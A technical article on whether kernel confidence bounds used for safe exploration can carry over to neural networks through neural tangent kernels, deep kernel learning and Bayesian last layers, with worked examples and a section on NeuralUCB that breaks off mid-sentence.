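# Neural tangent kernels, deep kernel learning and Bayesian last layers as routes to kernel-style safety guarantees for neural networks

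## What does a kernel confidence bound guarantee, and what does it assume?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown system by experiment when some experiments could do harm. For example, an engineer tuning a walking robot has to try different controller settings, some of which will make it fall. A safe exploration algorithm uses the results so far to choose each new setting, and tries only settings that are very likely to be harmless.

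The best-developed algorithms of this kind use Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty for every possible input. Under certain assumptions, an interval around the prediction provably contains the true value with high probability. An algorithm that tries only inputs whose whole interval is on the safe side therefore has a safety guarantee. The proof uses a kernel, a function k(x, x') that describes how strongly the unknown function's values at two inputs are related, and assumes this kernel was fixed before the data were collected. A neural network learns from the data which inputs to treat as alike, so whether the guarantee can extend to it depends on what the proof requires of the kernel.

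In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) posed the problem as optimising an unknown function from noisy samples while keeping every sampled value above a safety threshold. They tried their algorithm, SafeOpt, on movie recommendation and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) extended the idea to an agent that must travel between states, such as a rover on unmapped terrain, and avoid places it cannot safely leave. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 hardware studies that tune controllers by Bayesian optimisation, which is optimisation guided by a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process. It traces the safe variant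 in control engineering to work from 2016.

### Gaussian-process regression and the RKHS

Let f be the unknown function. At each step the algorithm chooses an input x and observes y = f(x) + ε, where ε is noise. A common kernel is the squared exponential, k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖²/2l²). It equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, more slowly when the length l is larger. A symmetric function can serve as a kernel if the matrix of its values at every finite set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues.

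A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, with the kernel supplying the covariances. Conditioning it on t observations gives a prediction μ and a predictive standard deviation σ:

μ(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here K_t is the t × t matrix of kernel values between the observed inputs, k_t(x) is the vector of kernel values between those inputs and x, y is the vector of observations, and λ is the model's assumed noise variance.

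The observations y appear in the first formula but not in the second. With a fixed kernel, σ therefore depends only on where the algorithm has measured, and it stays the same even when the results contradict the model. The kernel also determines how fast σ shrinks at a new input. Suppose that k(x, x) = 1 everywhere and that the algorithm has measured only one neighbour x', very many times. Then σ²(x) approaches 1 − k(x, x')². This makes σ(x) about 0.2 when k(x, x') = 0.98 and about 0.05 when k(x, x') = 0.9987, so raising the kernel value by less than 0.02 cuts the reported uncertainty to a quarter.

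The same kernel also defines a space of ordinary, non-random functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS. One builds it from weighted sums of the form Σ cᵢ k(·, xᵢ), adds the limits of such sums, and measures the size of a function by a norm whose square is Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). As Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, set out, every kernel has exactly one such space, so that choosing a kernel amounts to choosing a space and a norm. The name comes from the reproducing property: the value f(x) equals the inner product of f with the function k(·, x). It follows that

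|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖k(·, x) − k(·, x')‖,

which is the sense in which the norm measures complexity. For two inputs with kernel value 0.98, the last factor is 0.2, and a function of norm 1 can differ by at most 0.2 between them. A function that jumps between inputs which the kernel rates as nearly identical must have a large norm.

Kanagawa and colleagues also review the identity that connects the two views. For noise-free data, σ(x) equals the worst error that interpolation can make at x over all functions of norm 1. If the true function has norm at most B, the error is at most Bσ(x), with no probability involved. The rest of the confidence bound accounts for noise.

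The Bayesian and RKHS views make different assumptions about f, though. A Bayesian treats f as a random draw from the Gaussian process. When the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the squared exponential kernel, such a draw lies outside the RKHS with probability one. In the safety literature, f is mostly treated as a fixed, unknown function with bounded RKHS norm, and the Gaussian process serves only to calculate μ and σ.

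### The bound

The form of the result that most later work cites comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, who study bandit problems, where an algorithm repeatedly picks an option and sees a noisy reward. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every input x and at every step simultaneously,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x), with β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))).

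| Symbol | Meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| μ(x), σ(x) | prediction and predictive standard deviation after the steps so far | calculation from kernel and data |
| B | upper limit on the RKHS norm of f | assumption |
| R | scale of the noise | assumption |
| γ | maximum information gain after the steps so far | property of kernel and domain |
| δ | probability that the bound fails anywhere, ever | free choice |
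| β | confidence multiplier | calculation from the four rows above |

The noise must be R-sub-Gaussian given the past, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Zero-mean noise between −R and R qualifies. The maximum information gain γ is the most information about f that noisy measurements at any t inputs could yield. It equals the maximum of ½ log det(I + λ⁻¹K) over all sets of t inputs, where K is the kernel matrix of the set. Chowdhury and Gopalan set λ = 1 + 2/T, where T is the total number of steps, and assume that k(x, x) is at most 1.

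If B = 1, R = 0.1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, then log(1/δ) is about 3.0, the square root is about 4.24, and β ≈ 1.42. Most of β comes from B. Srinivas and colleagues published an earlier bound of the same form in 2009, with β = √(2B² + 300γ log³(t/δ)), which is about 810 at step 100 with the same numbers. The earlier bound uses a smaller λ, which can shrink σ at most tenfold in this example, so its interval is still more than fifty times as wide.

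For safety, it is important that the bound holds at every input and every step simultaneously. An exploring algorithm uses its intervals to decide where to measure, so it seeks out inputs where they look favourable. A bound that held with 95% probability at each input separately would offer little protection against this selection. With the uniform bound, the probability that any interval misses the true value during the entire run is at most δ.

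*On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) calls the underlying inequality perhaps the best-known concentration result in Hilbert spaces. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) gives a related bound in which the regularisation λ need not match the noise variance. The practical complaint about the Chowdhury–Gopalan version is that it is loose. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, point out that B and γ are often hard to obtain accurately and that setting λ slightly above 1, whatever the true noise level, inflates σ considerably. With λ close to 1, a single input needs 24 repeated measurements before its σ falls from 1 to 0.2, so this looseness wastes experiments, though it does no harm.

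### From an interval to a safe set

Suppose an input x is safe when f(x) ≥ h. The lower end of the confidence interval is l(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x), and the safe set contains every input with l(x) ≥ h. While the confidence bound holds, f(x) ≥ l(x), so every input in the set is truly safe. When the algorithm measures an input in the set, σ falls at nearby inputs, l rises there, and the set can grow.

The user has to supply a few inputs already known to be safe as a starting point. Turchetta and colleagues add two refinements. They intersect each new interval with all earlier ones at the same input, which stops the safe set from shrinking. They also extend the set to neighbours using a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast f can change with distance. A state s then counts as safe if some state s' in the previous safe set satisfies l(s') − L·d(s, s') ≥ h, where d is the distance.

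The argument does not require a Gaussian process. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) assume that, for some β, with probability 1 − δ the interval of half-width βσ contains the true dynamics everywhere. They call a model with this property well-calibrated and note that any such model is enough for safety. They use the Gaussian process for a separate result about how much of the safe region the algorithm eventually explores. In their experiment, a neural network controls a simulated pendulum, while a Gaussian process models the dynamics. A neural network could model the dynamics too, if someone could show that it is well-calibrated.

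The cost of being wrong about this is easy to see with the numbers above. Let the threshold be h = 0 and the prediction at some untried input be μ = 0.25. If σ = 0.2, the lower end of the interval is 0.25 − 1.42 × 0.2 ≈ −0.03, and the input stays outside the safe set. If the model reports σ = 0.05 instead, the lower end is about 0.18 and the algorithm is free to try it. Now suppose that the true value is −0.02. The wider interval contains it and the narrower one does not, so the second model sends the algorithm to an unsafe input with a certificate of safety attached. The two kernel values from earlier, 0.98 and 0.9987, are enough to produce this difference in σ. (A different kernel would also have its own B and γ; the example holds β fixed to isolate the effect of σ.)

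A σ that is too large only slows or stops exploration, but a σ or β that is too small can remove the protection altogether. A β that is too small is a real concern because practitioners often guess its value.

### Why the bound holds

The proof is clearest in terms of features. Define the feature map φ(x) = k(·, x), and treat functions in the RKHS as (possibly infinite) vectors, so that k(x, x') = φ(x)ᵀφ(x') and f(x) = fᵀφ(x). Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the features of the observed inputs, and let V = ΦᵀΦ + λI. Chowdhury and Gopalan show that the formulas for the Gaussian process then become

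μ(x) = φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹Φᵀy and σ²(x) = λ φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹φ(x).

This is linear regression on the features with a penalty on large weights. Since y = Φf + ε, where ε now stands for the whole vector of noise, the error splits in two:

f(x) − μ(x) = λ φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹f − φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹S, where S = Σ εₛφ(xₛ).

The first term is the regularisation error, which is present even without noise because the penalty pulls the fitted weights towards zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths) bounds this error by ‖f‖ times the length of λV⁻¹φ(x). That length is at most σ(x) because V is at least as large as λI. The error is therefore at most Bσ(x), the first part of the confidence bound.

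The second term is the noise error. The same inequality bounds it by σ(x)/√λ times √(SᵀV⁻¹S), where S is the sum of the feature vectors, each multiplied by the noise in its measurement, and V⁻¹ rescales S according to how often the algorithm has measured in each direction. We still need to show that this rescaled sum stays small throughout the run.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, had done this for features of finite dimension. Pick any fixed vector g and, for each step s, form the factor

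Dₛ = exp(εₛ gᵀφ(xₛ) − R²(gᵀφ(xₛ))²/2).

The input xₛ is fixed before the noise εₛ arrives. If the feature map is also fixed by then, gᵀφ(xₛ) is a known number, and the definition of sub-Gaussian noise implies that the expected value of Dₛ, given the past, is at most 1. The product of these factors over successive steps is a supermartingale whose expected value never exceeds 1. Averaging it over a Gaussian distribution for g gives a closed expression in SᵀV⁻¹S and the determinant of V. This average is non-negative and has mean at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ at any given step. A stopping-time argument, which considers the first step at which the bound would fail, extends the result to all steps at once.

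Chowdhury and Gopalan extended this argument to infinite dimensions, where the earlier bound breaks down because it grows with the number of features. They average over random functions drawn from the Gaussian process and over a second, auxiliary source of randomness. The resulting bound is √(SᵀV⁻¹S) ≤ R√(2 log(√D/δ)), where D is the determinant of a slightly enlarged I + K_t. Substituting log D ≤ 2γ + 2 gives the expression for β. The "+ 1" in that expression comes from the enlargement.

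### Three conditions that learned features can break

Each stage of the proof uses something about the features, and for a kernel fixed in advance it is easy to overlook how much.

The first line, f(x) = fᵀφ(x), assumes realizability, meaning that the true function is an exact weighted sum of the features. This is a fairly mild assumption for the squared exponential kernel, since functions in its RKHS can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain arbitrarily closely, as Reed and colleagues note, although the approximating functions may have enormous norms. A network whose last hidden layer has 64 units has only 64 features, and their weighted sums make up a small subset of all continuous functions. Any part of f that these sums can't represent remains as permanent error. The predictive standard deviation σ doesn't include this error because it depends only on the features of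 the inputs, so σ can approach zero while the error remains.

A second condition is that the norm bound holds for the kernel actually in use. Each kernel has its own norm, so a statement such as "f has norm at most 1" can be true for one kernel and false for another. Suppose a network halves all its features during training and doubles its last-layer weights to compensate. Its predictions stay the same, but the kernel shrinks to a quarter of its former value, the norm of f doubles, and σ at an unvisited input drops from 1 to 0.5. Suppose also that f(x) = 1 at that input, which is possible for a function of norm 1 under the old kernel. With B still set to 1, and R and δ as in the example, the interval before any data arrive is 0 ± 0.64, which excludes the true value. Raising B to 2 would fix the interval, but an algorithm can only do this if it can track the norm as the features change, and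 estimating B from data is itself hard.

The remaining condition, implicit in the factor Dₛ, is that the features must not depend on the noise they multiply. The bound does allow the algorithm to choose its *inputs* in response to past noise, which exploration requires. But a network retrained at step 100 assigns new feature vectors to all the earlier inputs, and those vectors depend on the earlier observations, including their noise. The quantity gᵀφ(xₛ) is then no longer a known number when εₛ arrives, and the expected value of Dₛ can exceed 1.

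As an extreme case, suppose the true function is zero everywhere and each noise value is +R or −R with equal probability. After 100 observations, a very flexible network memorises the data and produces a single feature, equal to +1 at inputs where the noise was positive and −1 where it was negative. The zero function is this feature with weight zero, so it has norm zero and the first two conditions hold. Regression with λ = 1 fits a weight of about 0.99R, so its predictions are wrong by that amount at every observed input. The predictive standard deviation is about 0.1, and with δ = 0.05 the noise part of the bound allows an error of only 0.32R. The interval is too narrow by a factor of three, even though the formula was applied correctly. If someone had fixed the same pattern of plus and minus ones before the experiment, the noise would have largely cancelled and the error would have been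 well within the bound.

Real networks seldom memorise noise this neatly, and the example doesn't show how large the effect usually is, but it does show that the third condition matters. The condition can also fail without a neural network. Fitting the length l of a squared exponential kernel to the same data that later enter the bound violates it too, though a single adjustable number leaves far less room to fit the noise.

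In a test on temperature sensors, Chowdhury and Gopalan estimated the kernel from five days of readings and ran the algorithms on the next two days, which respects the third condition. However, they set γ to 1, a value found by cross-validation, instead of using the theoretical quantity. On two standard benchmark functions, where no algorithm knew a suitable kernel, older methods without such confidence bounds did better than theirs. They conjectured that algorithms built on confidence bounds are somewhat less robust to the choice of kernel. The experiments measured lost reward, not how often the intervals failed. The paper suggests future work on the case where the algorithm has to learn the kernel as it runs.

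Later inequalities have relaxed some of the assumptions. For example, *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) contains a version in which the limit on the noise variance may depend on the data. The limit must still be predictable, meaning that the past determines it before the next noise value arrives.

### Three routes from networks to kernel bounds

One way to meet the conditions is to use a network whose features hardly change during training. When a network is very wide and training moves each weight only slightly, the gradients of its output with respect to the weights stay almost constant. The inner products of these gradients define the neural tangent kernel. The random initial weights determine this kernel before the first observation, which would satisfy the third condition. However, the argument is exact only in the limit of infinitely many units per layer.

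Deep kernel learning lets the features change and puts a Gaussian process on top. A network g transforms the inputs, and an ordinary kernel k compares the results. The combination k(g(x), g(x')) is also a valid kernel, with its own RKHS and norm. Reed and colleagues use such kernels to compute safety certificates for control systems. For any fixed g, the formulas for μ and σ apply unchanged. But g is usually learned from the data, so all three conditions must be justified again.

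The third route, the Bayesian last layer, models uncertainty only in the final layer's weights and treats all earlier layers as known. The model is then linear in a finite number of features, which is the setting that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues analysed, so no infinite-dimensional theory is needed. If the earlier layers are trained on separate data and then frozen, the features are independent of the noise, but the true function may still not be a weighted sum of them.

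## When does a neural network behave like a fixed kernel?

A very wide network behaves like a fixed kernel if its weights and learning rate are scaled suitably. Researchers call this the kernel regime, and its drawback is that the network keeps the features it started with.

### From gradients to kernel regression

Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network with weights θ, let θ₀ be the initial weights, and write f₀(x) for the initial output. For small changes in the weights,

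f(x; θ) ≈ f₀(x) + φ(x)ᵀ(θ − θ₀), where φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ₀).

The gradient φ(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output at x. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, although usually not in x, so it is linear regression with φ as the feature map. Its kernel is

Θ(x, x') = φ(x)ᵀφ(x').

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced and named the neural tangent kernel, Θ. Θ(x, x') is large when the weight changes that raise the output at x also raise it at x'.

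Now train the network by gradient descent on the squared loss ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². If the steps are very small, the chain rule gives the rate at which the output at any input x changes with training time τ:

df(x)/dτ = −Σᵢ Θ_τ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

This equation is exact for a network of any width. Θ_τ is the empirical NTK, computed from the network's current gradients, and in general it changes as the weights change. If it stays constant, the equation is linear and has an explicit solution. With X for the training inputs and y for the observations, the output tends to

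f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

The second term is kernel regression on the initial network's errors. Adding a penalty ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss replaces the inverse with (Θ(X, X) + λI)⁻¹, and the second term becomes the Gaussian-process prediction μ(x) for the kernel Θ. The initial output f₀ is a random function independent of the data, so an algorithm that requires μ itself must subtract f₀ from the trained network's output.

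In the linear model, the RKHS norm of a function is the shortest distance the weights must move from θ₀ to add that function to the output. Imposing the norm bound B therefore means assuming that the linearised network can reach the true function by moving its weights a distance of at most B.

Jacot and colleagues proved that, as a network's width goes to infinity, its empirical NTK at initialisation converges to a deterministic kernel that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. In this limit, the kernel then stays constant throughout any fixed period of training. Their proof takes the layer widths to infinity one after another and assumes a smooth nonlinearity. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) reports that Yang later extended the convergence result to many architectures and to layers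 that widen together.

### Why the weights barely need to move

A network with one hidden layer of m units is enough to see the mechanism:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ uⱼ h(wⱼᵀx).

Here h is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), h(z) = max(0, z), and all the weights start as independent standard Gaussians. The signs of the uⱼ are random at first, so the m terms largely cancel and their sum is of order √m. The factor 1/√m brings the output to order 1.

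Training moves the weights in a coordinated way, so their effects on the output add up instead of cancelling. When m = 10,000, moving one weight by 0.01 changes the output by roughly 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, because of the factor 1/√m. If one weight in every unit moves this much in the helpful direction, the output changes by about 1. In general, each weight moves by about 1/√m, which becomes negligible relative to its initial size as m grows.

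The gradients are h(wⱼᵀx)/√m for the output weight uⱼ and uⱼh'(wⱼᵀx)x/√m for the hidden weights wⱼ. When all the weights move by about 0.01, uⱼ and h(wⱼᵀx) change by about that much. The slope h' of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, and it switches only in the fewer than one in a hundred units whose input wⱼᵀx was within about 0.01 of zero. The inner products of the gradients therefore hardly change.

Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020), in *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, write the factor in front of the sum as α/m to make the role of scaling explicit. The linear approximation becomes accurate when α grows like √m, because with a larger α the weights can move less and still produce the same change in the output. With a constant α, the weights have to move substantially however wide the network is, so width alone does not put a network in the kernel regime.

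### The kernel for two inputs

Summing the products of the gradients gives

Θ(x, x') = (1/m) Σⱼ h(wⱼᵀx)h(wⱼᵀx') + xᵀx' · (1/m) Σⱼ uⱼ² h'(wⱼᵀx)h'(wⱼᵀx').

The first part comes from the output weights and the second from the hidden weights. Each is an average over independent units, so by the law of large numbers it converges to its expected value.

Let x = (1, 0) and x' = (0, 1). Then wᵀx and wᵀx' are the two components of w, which are independent Gaussians. For Θ(x, x), the first part is the expected value of max(0, w₁)², which is ½. The second is the probability that w₁ is positive, also ½, so Θ(x, x) = 1. For Θ(x, x'), the first part is the square of the mean of max(0, w₁), which is 1/(2π), and the second is zero because xᵀx' = 0, so Θ(x, x') ≈ 0.159. A noise-free measurement at x would reduce the predictive standard deviation at x' only from 1 to 0.987.

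For any two inputs of length 1 at an angle ψ, the same calculation gives

Θ = [sin ψ + 2(π − ψ) cos ψ] / 2π.

The kernel value is about 0.47 for two inputs 60 degrees apart and 0.98 for two that are 5.5 degrees apart. In the 5.5-degree case, a measurement at one input reduces σ at the other to about 0.2.

Deeper networks follow a recursion that Jacot and colleagues derived. Let C_L(x, x') be the covariance of the outputs of an L-layer network over random initial weights, and let Ċ_L be the corresponding average product of slopes. Then

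Θ_{L+1} = Θ_L · Ċ_{L+1} + C_{L+1}.

The last layer contributes C, and all earlier layers contribute the product. They also proved that, on inputs of length 1, the kernel is positive definite for every nonlinearity that is not a polynomial, so the matrix Θ(X, X) is invertible whenever no two inputs are the same.

### How wide is wide enough?

The empirical NTK of a finite network differs from its limit because the initial weights are a random sample and because training moves them. In the standard bounds, both effects shrink at least as fast as about 1/√m, where m is the network's width.

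For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the kernel value has mean 0.159 and standard deviation 0.47/√m, or 0.047 for 100 units and 0.005 for 10,000. This sampling error does not by itself break the conditions of the confidence bound, because the empirical NTK at initialisation is a valid kernel at any width and is chosen without using the data. An engineer who trained the linearised model instead of the network could use the bound directly, provided the norm bound B held for this particular random kernel.

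The kernel's movement during training is a more serious problem, since the features then depend on the data. Jacot and colleagues proved that the weights, activations and kernel all change by order 1/√m in a network of width m. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved that below a critical learning rate, the whole training path of a sufficiently wide network stays within order 1/√m of the path of its linearised version. When they measured the kernel's change on small image sets, it was closer to 1/m.

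These rates omit constants that depend on the depth and the data. One step of the proof by Jacot and colleagues bounds the training signal that reaches each layer by the product of the norms of the scaled weight matrices above it. For a square matrix of random Gaussian weights, this norm is about 2, so the bound grows about a thousandfold over ten layers. Such bounds lead to a width requirement that is exponential in the depth. Other proofs use the fact that random layers typically leave the length of a signal nearly unchanged, and their width requirement is polynomial in the depth.

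The width must also grow with the data, because the weights have to move further to fit more of it. The squared distance they move is rᵀΘ(X, X)⁻¹r, where r is the vector of initial errors. For example, if two inputs have a kernel value of 0.98 and both outputs must rise by 1, the weights move a distance of about 1. If one output must rise by 1 and the other fall by 1, the distance is 10, because the gradients at the two inputs are nearly the same and only the small difference between them can separate the outputs. The network would then have to be a hundred times as wide to keep the movement of each weight as small as in the first case.

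More generally, the squared distance is at most ‖r‖² divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Θ(X, X). For N points with errors of order 1, this bound is of order N divided by that eigenvalue. As *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) notes, the eigenvalue also sets the speed of training. Full proofs must control every unit throughout training, and require a width polynomial in N, often of high degree. This requirement is poorly suited to safe exploration, because the algorithm keeps adding measurements, many of them close together at the edge of the safe set. Penalizing weight movement helps, but the network then fits differences between neighbouring inputs less closely.

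Extra depth also changes the limiting kernel. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) expands the ReLU recursion for large depth at infinite width. Each layer makes the representations of two different inputs slightly more alike. The expansion implies that, as depth grows, the ratio Θ(x, x')/Θ(x, x) for inputs of equal length tends to ¼ whatever the angle between them. A noise-free measurement would then reduce σ by about 3% at every other input, near or far, so a safe set could hardly grow. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022) studies networks whose depth and width grow together, and finds that representations also drift towards being identical, on average, at finite width.

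### What the kernel regime gives up

People choose neural networks largely because the hidden layers learn useful features. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) show that in a network with one hidden layer of width m, the activations change by only about 1/√m during training under the NTK scaling. The inner products between the activations of different inputs therefore stay at their initial values as the width goes to infinity.

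A fixed kernel affects how a safe exploration algorithm generalises. In a fully connected network, the recursion for Θ starts from xᵀx', so the kernel depends only on the lengths of the raw inputs and the angle between them. Suppose a walking robot's controller has ten settings, and only one determines whether the robot falls. Two controllers that agree on this setting but differ in the other nine are equally safe, yet the kernel may assign them a low similarity, which more data won't change. Yang and Hu cite an earlier result that networks whose features change during training can pick out this kind of low-dimensional structure, while networks in the NTK limit can't.

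Pretraining on related tasks does not help in the kernel regime either. Suppose an engineer pretrains a network on a simulator and then fits a new last layer to measurements from the real robot. The pretrained features have the same inner products as random ones, so the simulator data have no effect on the new fit. Yang and Hu prove that pretraining still does not help if the engineer replaces the last layer and fine-tunes the whole network. They also trained word embeddings, vectors meant to place related words close together. The embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random in the NTK limit but formed separate groups in networks that learned features.

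One commenter on the forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* objected to the claim that nothing is learned, arguing that a useful feature may be a combination of many activations and that many tiny coordinated changes can add up. The post's defender conceded that some combinations change noticeably, such as the one that weights each activation by its effect on the output, but expected that almost all others would not. Jacot and colleagues likewise describe a significant collective effect through which the lower layers still influence the output. The dispute makes little difference to a confidence bound, because the predictive standard deviation depends only on the kernel, which stays fixed on either view.

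So the infinite-width guarantee applies to kernel regression with one particular kernel. That kernel may suit some problems, but it has no built-in advantage over a squared exponential kernel with a well-chosen length scale.

### Scalings that keep features moving

The loss of features comes from the scaling, and other scalings avoid it. In the mean-field parametrisation, the factor in front of the sum is 1/m instead of 1/√m, and the learning rate is m times larger. Each unit contributes so little that the output can change by 1 only if the units change by an amount of order 1. The linear approximation therefore fails, and the kernel changes during training. The infinite-width limit is then an equation for how the distribution of the units' weights evolves, much like a density of interacting particles (Huang and Deng, 2027, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*).

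*Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) shows that when every later layer of a deep network has the mean-field scaling, the signals entering those layers vanish at initialisation. In one of the cases it analyses, all layers still learn features from the first gradient step onwards. Yang and Hu designed the maximal update parametrisation, which lets every layer learn as much as it can without the outputs growing without bound.

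| Parametrisation | Change in last hidden activations | Training at infinite width |
|---|---|---|
| NTK | about 1/√m | fixed kernel |
| Standard, with learning rate proportional to 1/m | about 1/√m | fixed kernel |
| Mean-field (one hidden layer) | order 1 | features and kernel change |
| Maximal update | order 1 | features and kernel change |

Yang and Hu prove that, for a broad family of scalings, the infinite-width limit of a network either learns features or behaves like kernel regression with a fixed kernel, but not both, provided that training is stable and changes the output. The theorem covers networks that use tanh or a smooth version of the ReLU and are trained for a number of steps that does not grow with the width. It applies only to the limit, so a finite network with the standard parametrisation can still learn features.

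### Two Gaussian processes and three variances

Wide networks give rise to two different Gaussian processes, and confusing them leads to the wrong uncertainty.

The first process, called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), describes an infinitely wide network before training. With random weights, the network's output is a draw from this process, whose kernel is the covariance C from the recursion. Conditioning the NNGP on data gives the prediction and variance of a Bayesian network, which averages over all weight settings according to their posterior probability. The second process uses Θ as its kernel. Its mean is the prediction that gradient descent reaches, apart from the term due to f₀.

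An engineer might also train many networks from different random starting points and use the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. Lee and colleagues derived this spread in the infinite-width limit and showed that in general it is not the posterior variance of any probabilistic model, because C governs the random starting functions while Θ governs how training corrects them.

In the one-hidden-layer example, C is the part of Θ that comes from the output weights. After one noise-free measurement at 60 degrees from x, the three standard deviations at x are as follows.

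| Source of uncertainty | Variance at x | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network (NNGP) | C(x, x) − C(x, X)C(X, X)⁻¹C(X, x) | 0.56 |
| Ensemble of trained networks | variance of f₀(x) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹f₀(X) | 0.57 |
| Gaussian process with the NTK | Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹Θ(X, x) | 0.88 |

The order is the same for any noise-free data set. The Bayesian network predicts f₀(x) from f₀(X) using the linear coefficients that give the smallest variance. The ensemble uses the NTK's coefficients instead. The NTK process uses the same coefficients as the ensemble but has the additional variance Θ − C, which comes from the weights below the last layer. Part of the gap in the table is a difference in scale, since the first two standard deviations are 0.71 and the third is 1 before the measurement.

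If the norm bound refers to the NTK, the confidence bound uses the σ in the bottom row. A function of norm 1 can differ from the noise-free prediction by as much as 0.88. Using the ensemble's 0.57 instead would make the intervals about a third too narrow, even at infinite width with a constant kernel. The ensemble is of no use in the feature-learning limits, where Yang and Hu show that the trained function becomes deterministic. Networks with different initial weights then end up agreeing everywhere, including at inputs far from any data.

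The three variances also depend on the scaling. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that, for a shallow network with standard initial weights, the limiting kernel retains only the part from the output weights. Θ then equals C up to a constant factor, and the ensemble's spread matches that of the Bayesian posterior. The same happens if the engineer trains only the last layer, which turns the network into regression on random features.

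A method by He and colleagues trains every layer and still gives the variance in the bottom row. It adds to each ensemble member a random function that training leaves unchanged. They draw a second set of random weights, set those of the last layer to zero, and take the inner product of these weights with the gradient φ(x). This function supplies exactly the missing variance Θ − C, so in the infinite-width limit every trained member is a sample from the posterior of the NTK process. For noisy data, they also add fresh noise to each member's targets and penalise the size or movement of the weights. The neural bandit algorithms with proven regret bounds need no ensemble because they compute σ from the gradients of a single network.

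## What do bandit algorithms built on the neural tangent kernel prove?

Neural bandit algorithms apply the kernel confidence bound to a trained network, on the assumption that the network is so wide that its gradients hardly change during training. Their main theorems limit the total reward the algorithm loses. A lemma in the proofs is more useful for safety because it gives a confidence interval for the network's predictions in every round. A safe set could in principle use this interval, but the interval includes error terms that vanish only at infinite width and contain constants that the proofs don't specify.

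### The bandit problem and regret

In a contextual bandit problem, an algorithm sees K options in each of T rounds, picks one and receives a noisy reward for it. A news site, for example, might choose which of K articles to show each visitor. A vector x, the context, describes each option. The option's expected reward r(x) lies between 0 and 1, and the noise is R-sub-Gaussian, as before.

Regret is the sum, over all T rounds, of the gap between the best option's expected reward and the chosen option's. It cannot exceed T, so an upper bound on regret is informative only if it grows more slowly than T. The average regret per round then tends to zero.

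### NeuralUCB step by step

*Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2020) introduced NeuralUCB, an algorithm that always picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB). Earlier neural bandits put a linear model on a network's last hidden layer, which worked well in practice but had no regret guarantees. NeuralUCB uses the gradients of all the layers.

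Let f(x; θ) be the output of a ReLU network with L layers of m units. The features are the scaled gradients φ(x; θ) = ∇f(x; θ)/√m. Their inner products at the initial weights θ₀ approximate the neural tangent kernel. Zhou and colleagues build the initial network from two identical halves with opposite signs in the last layer, and give both halves the same input. The initial output is then zero, so there is no random initial function f₀ to subtract.

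The regularisation λ must be at least 1 and at least 1/S², where S limits the size of the reward function. With λ = 1, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with the matrix Z equal to the identity.
2. For each option, compute U(x) = f(x; θ) + β√(φ(x; θ)ᵀ Z⁻¹ φ(x; θ)) with the current weights θ.
3. Pick the option with the largest U and observe its reward y.
4. Add φφᵀ for the chosen option to Z.
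5. Retrain the network from θ₀ by J steps of gradient descent on ½ Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)² + ½m‖θ − θ₀‖².
6. Recompute the multiplier β.

The square root in step 2 has the same form as the predictive standard deviation σ(x), but the features now change from round to round. Step 4 adds a term to Z using the gradient from before retraining and does not recompute the older terms. After 100 rounds, Z is a sum of 100 matrices computed from slightly different feature maps, so it does not correspond to any single kernel. The proof requires a network wide enough to make these differences negligible.

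### The confidence multiplier

Zhou and colleagues write the multiplier as γ_t. Since γ already denotes the information gain, call it β_t. With λ = 1 and a constant C,

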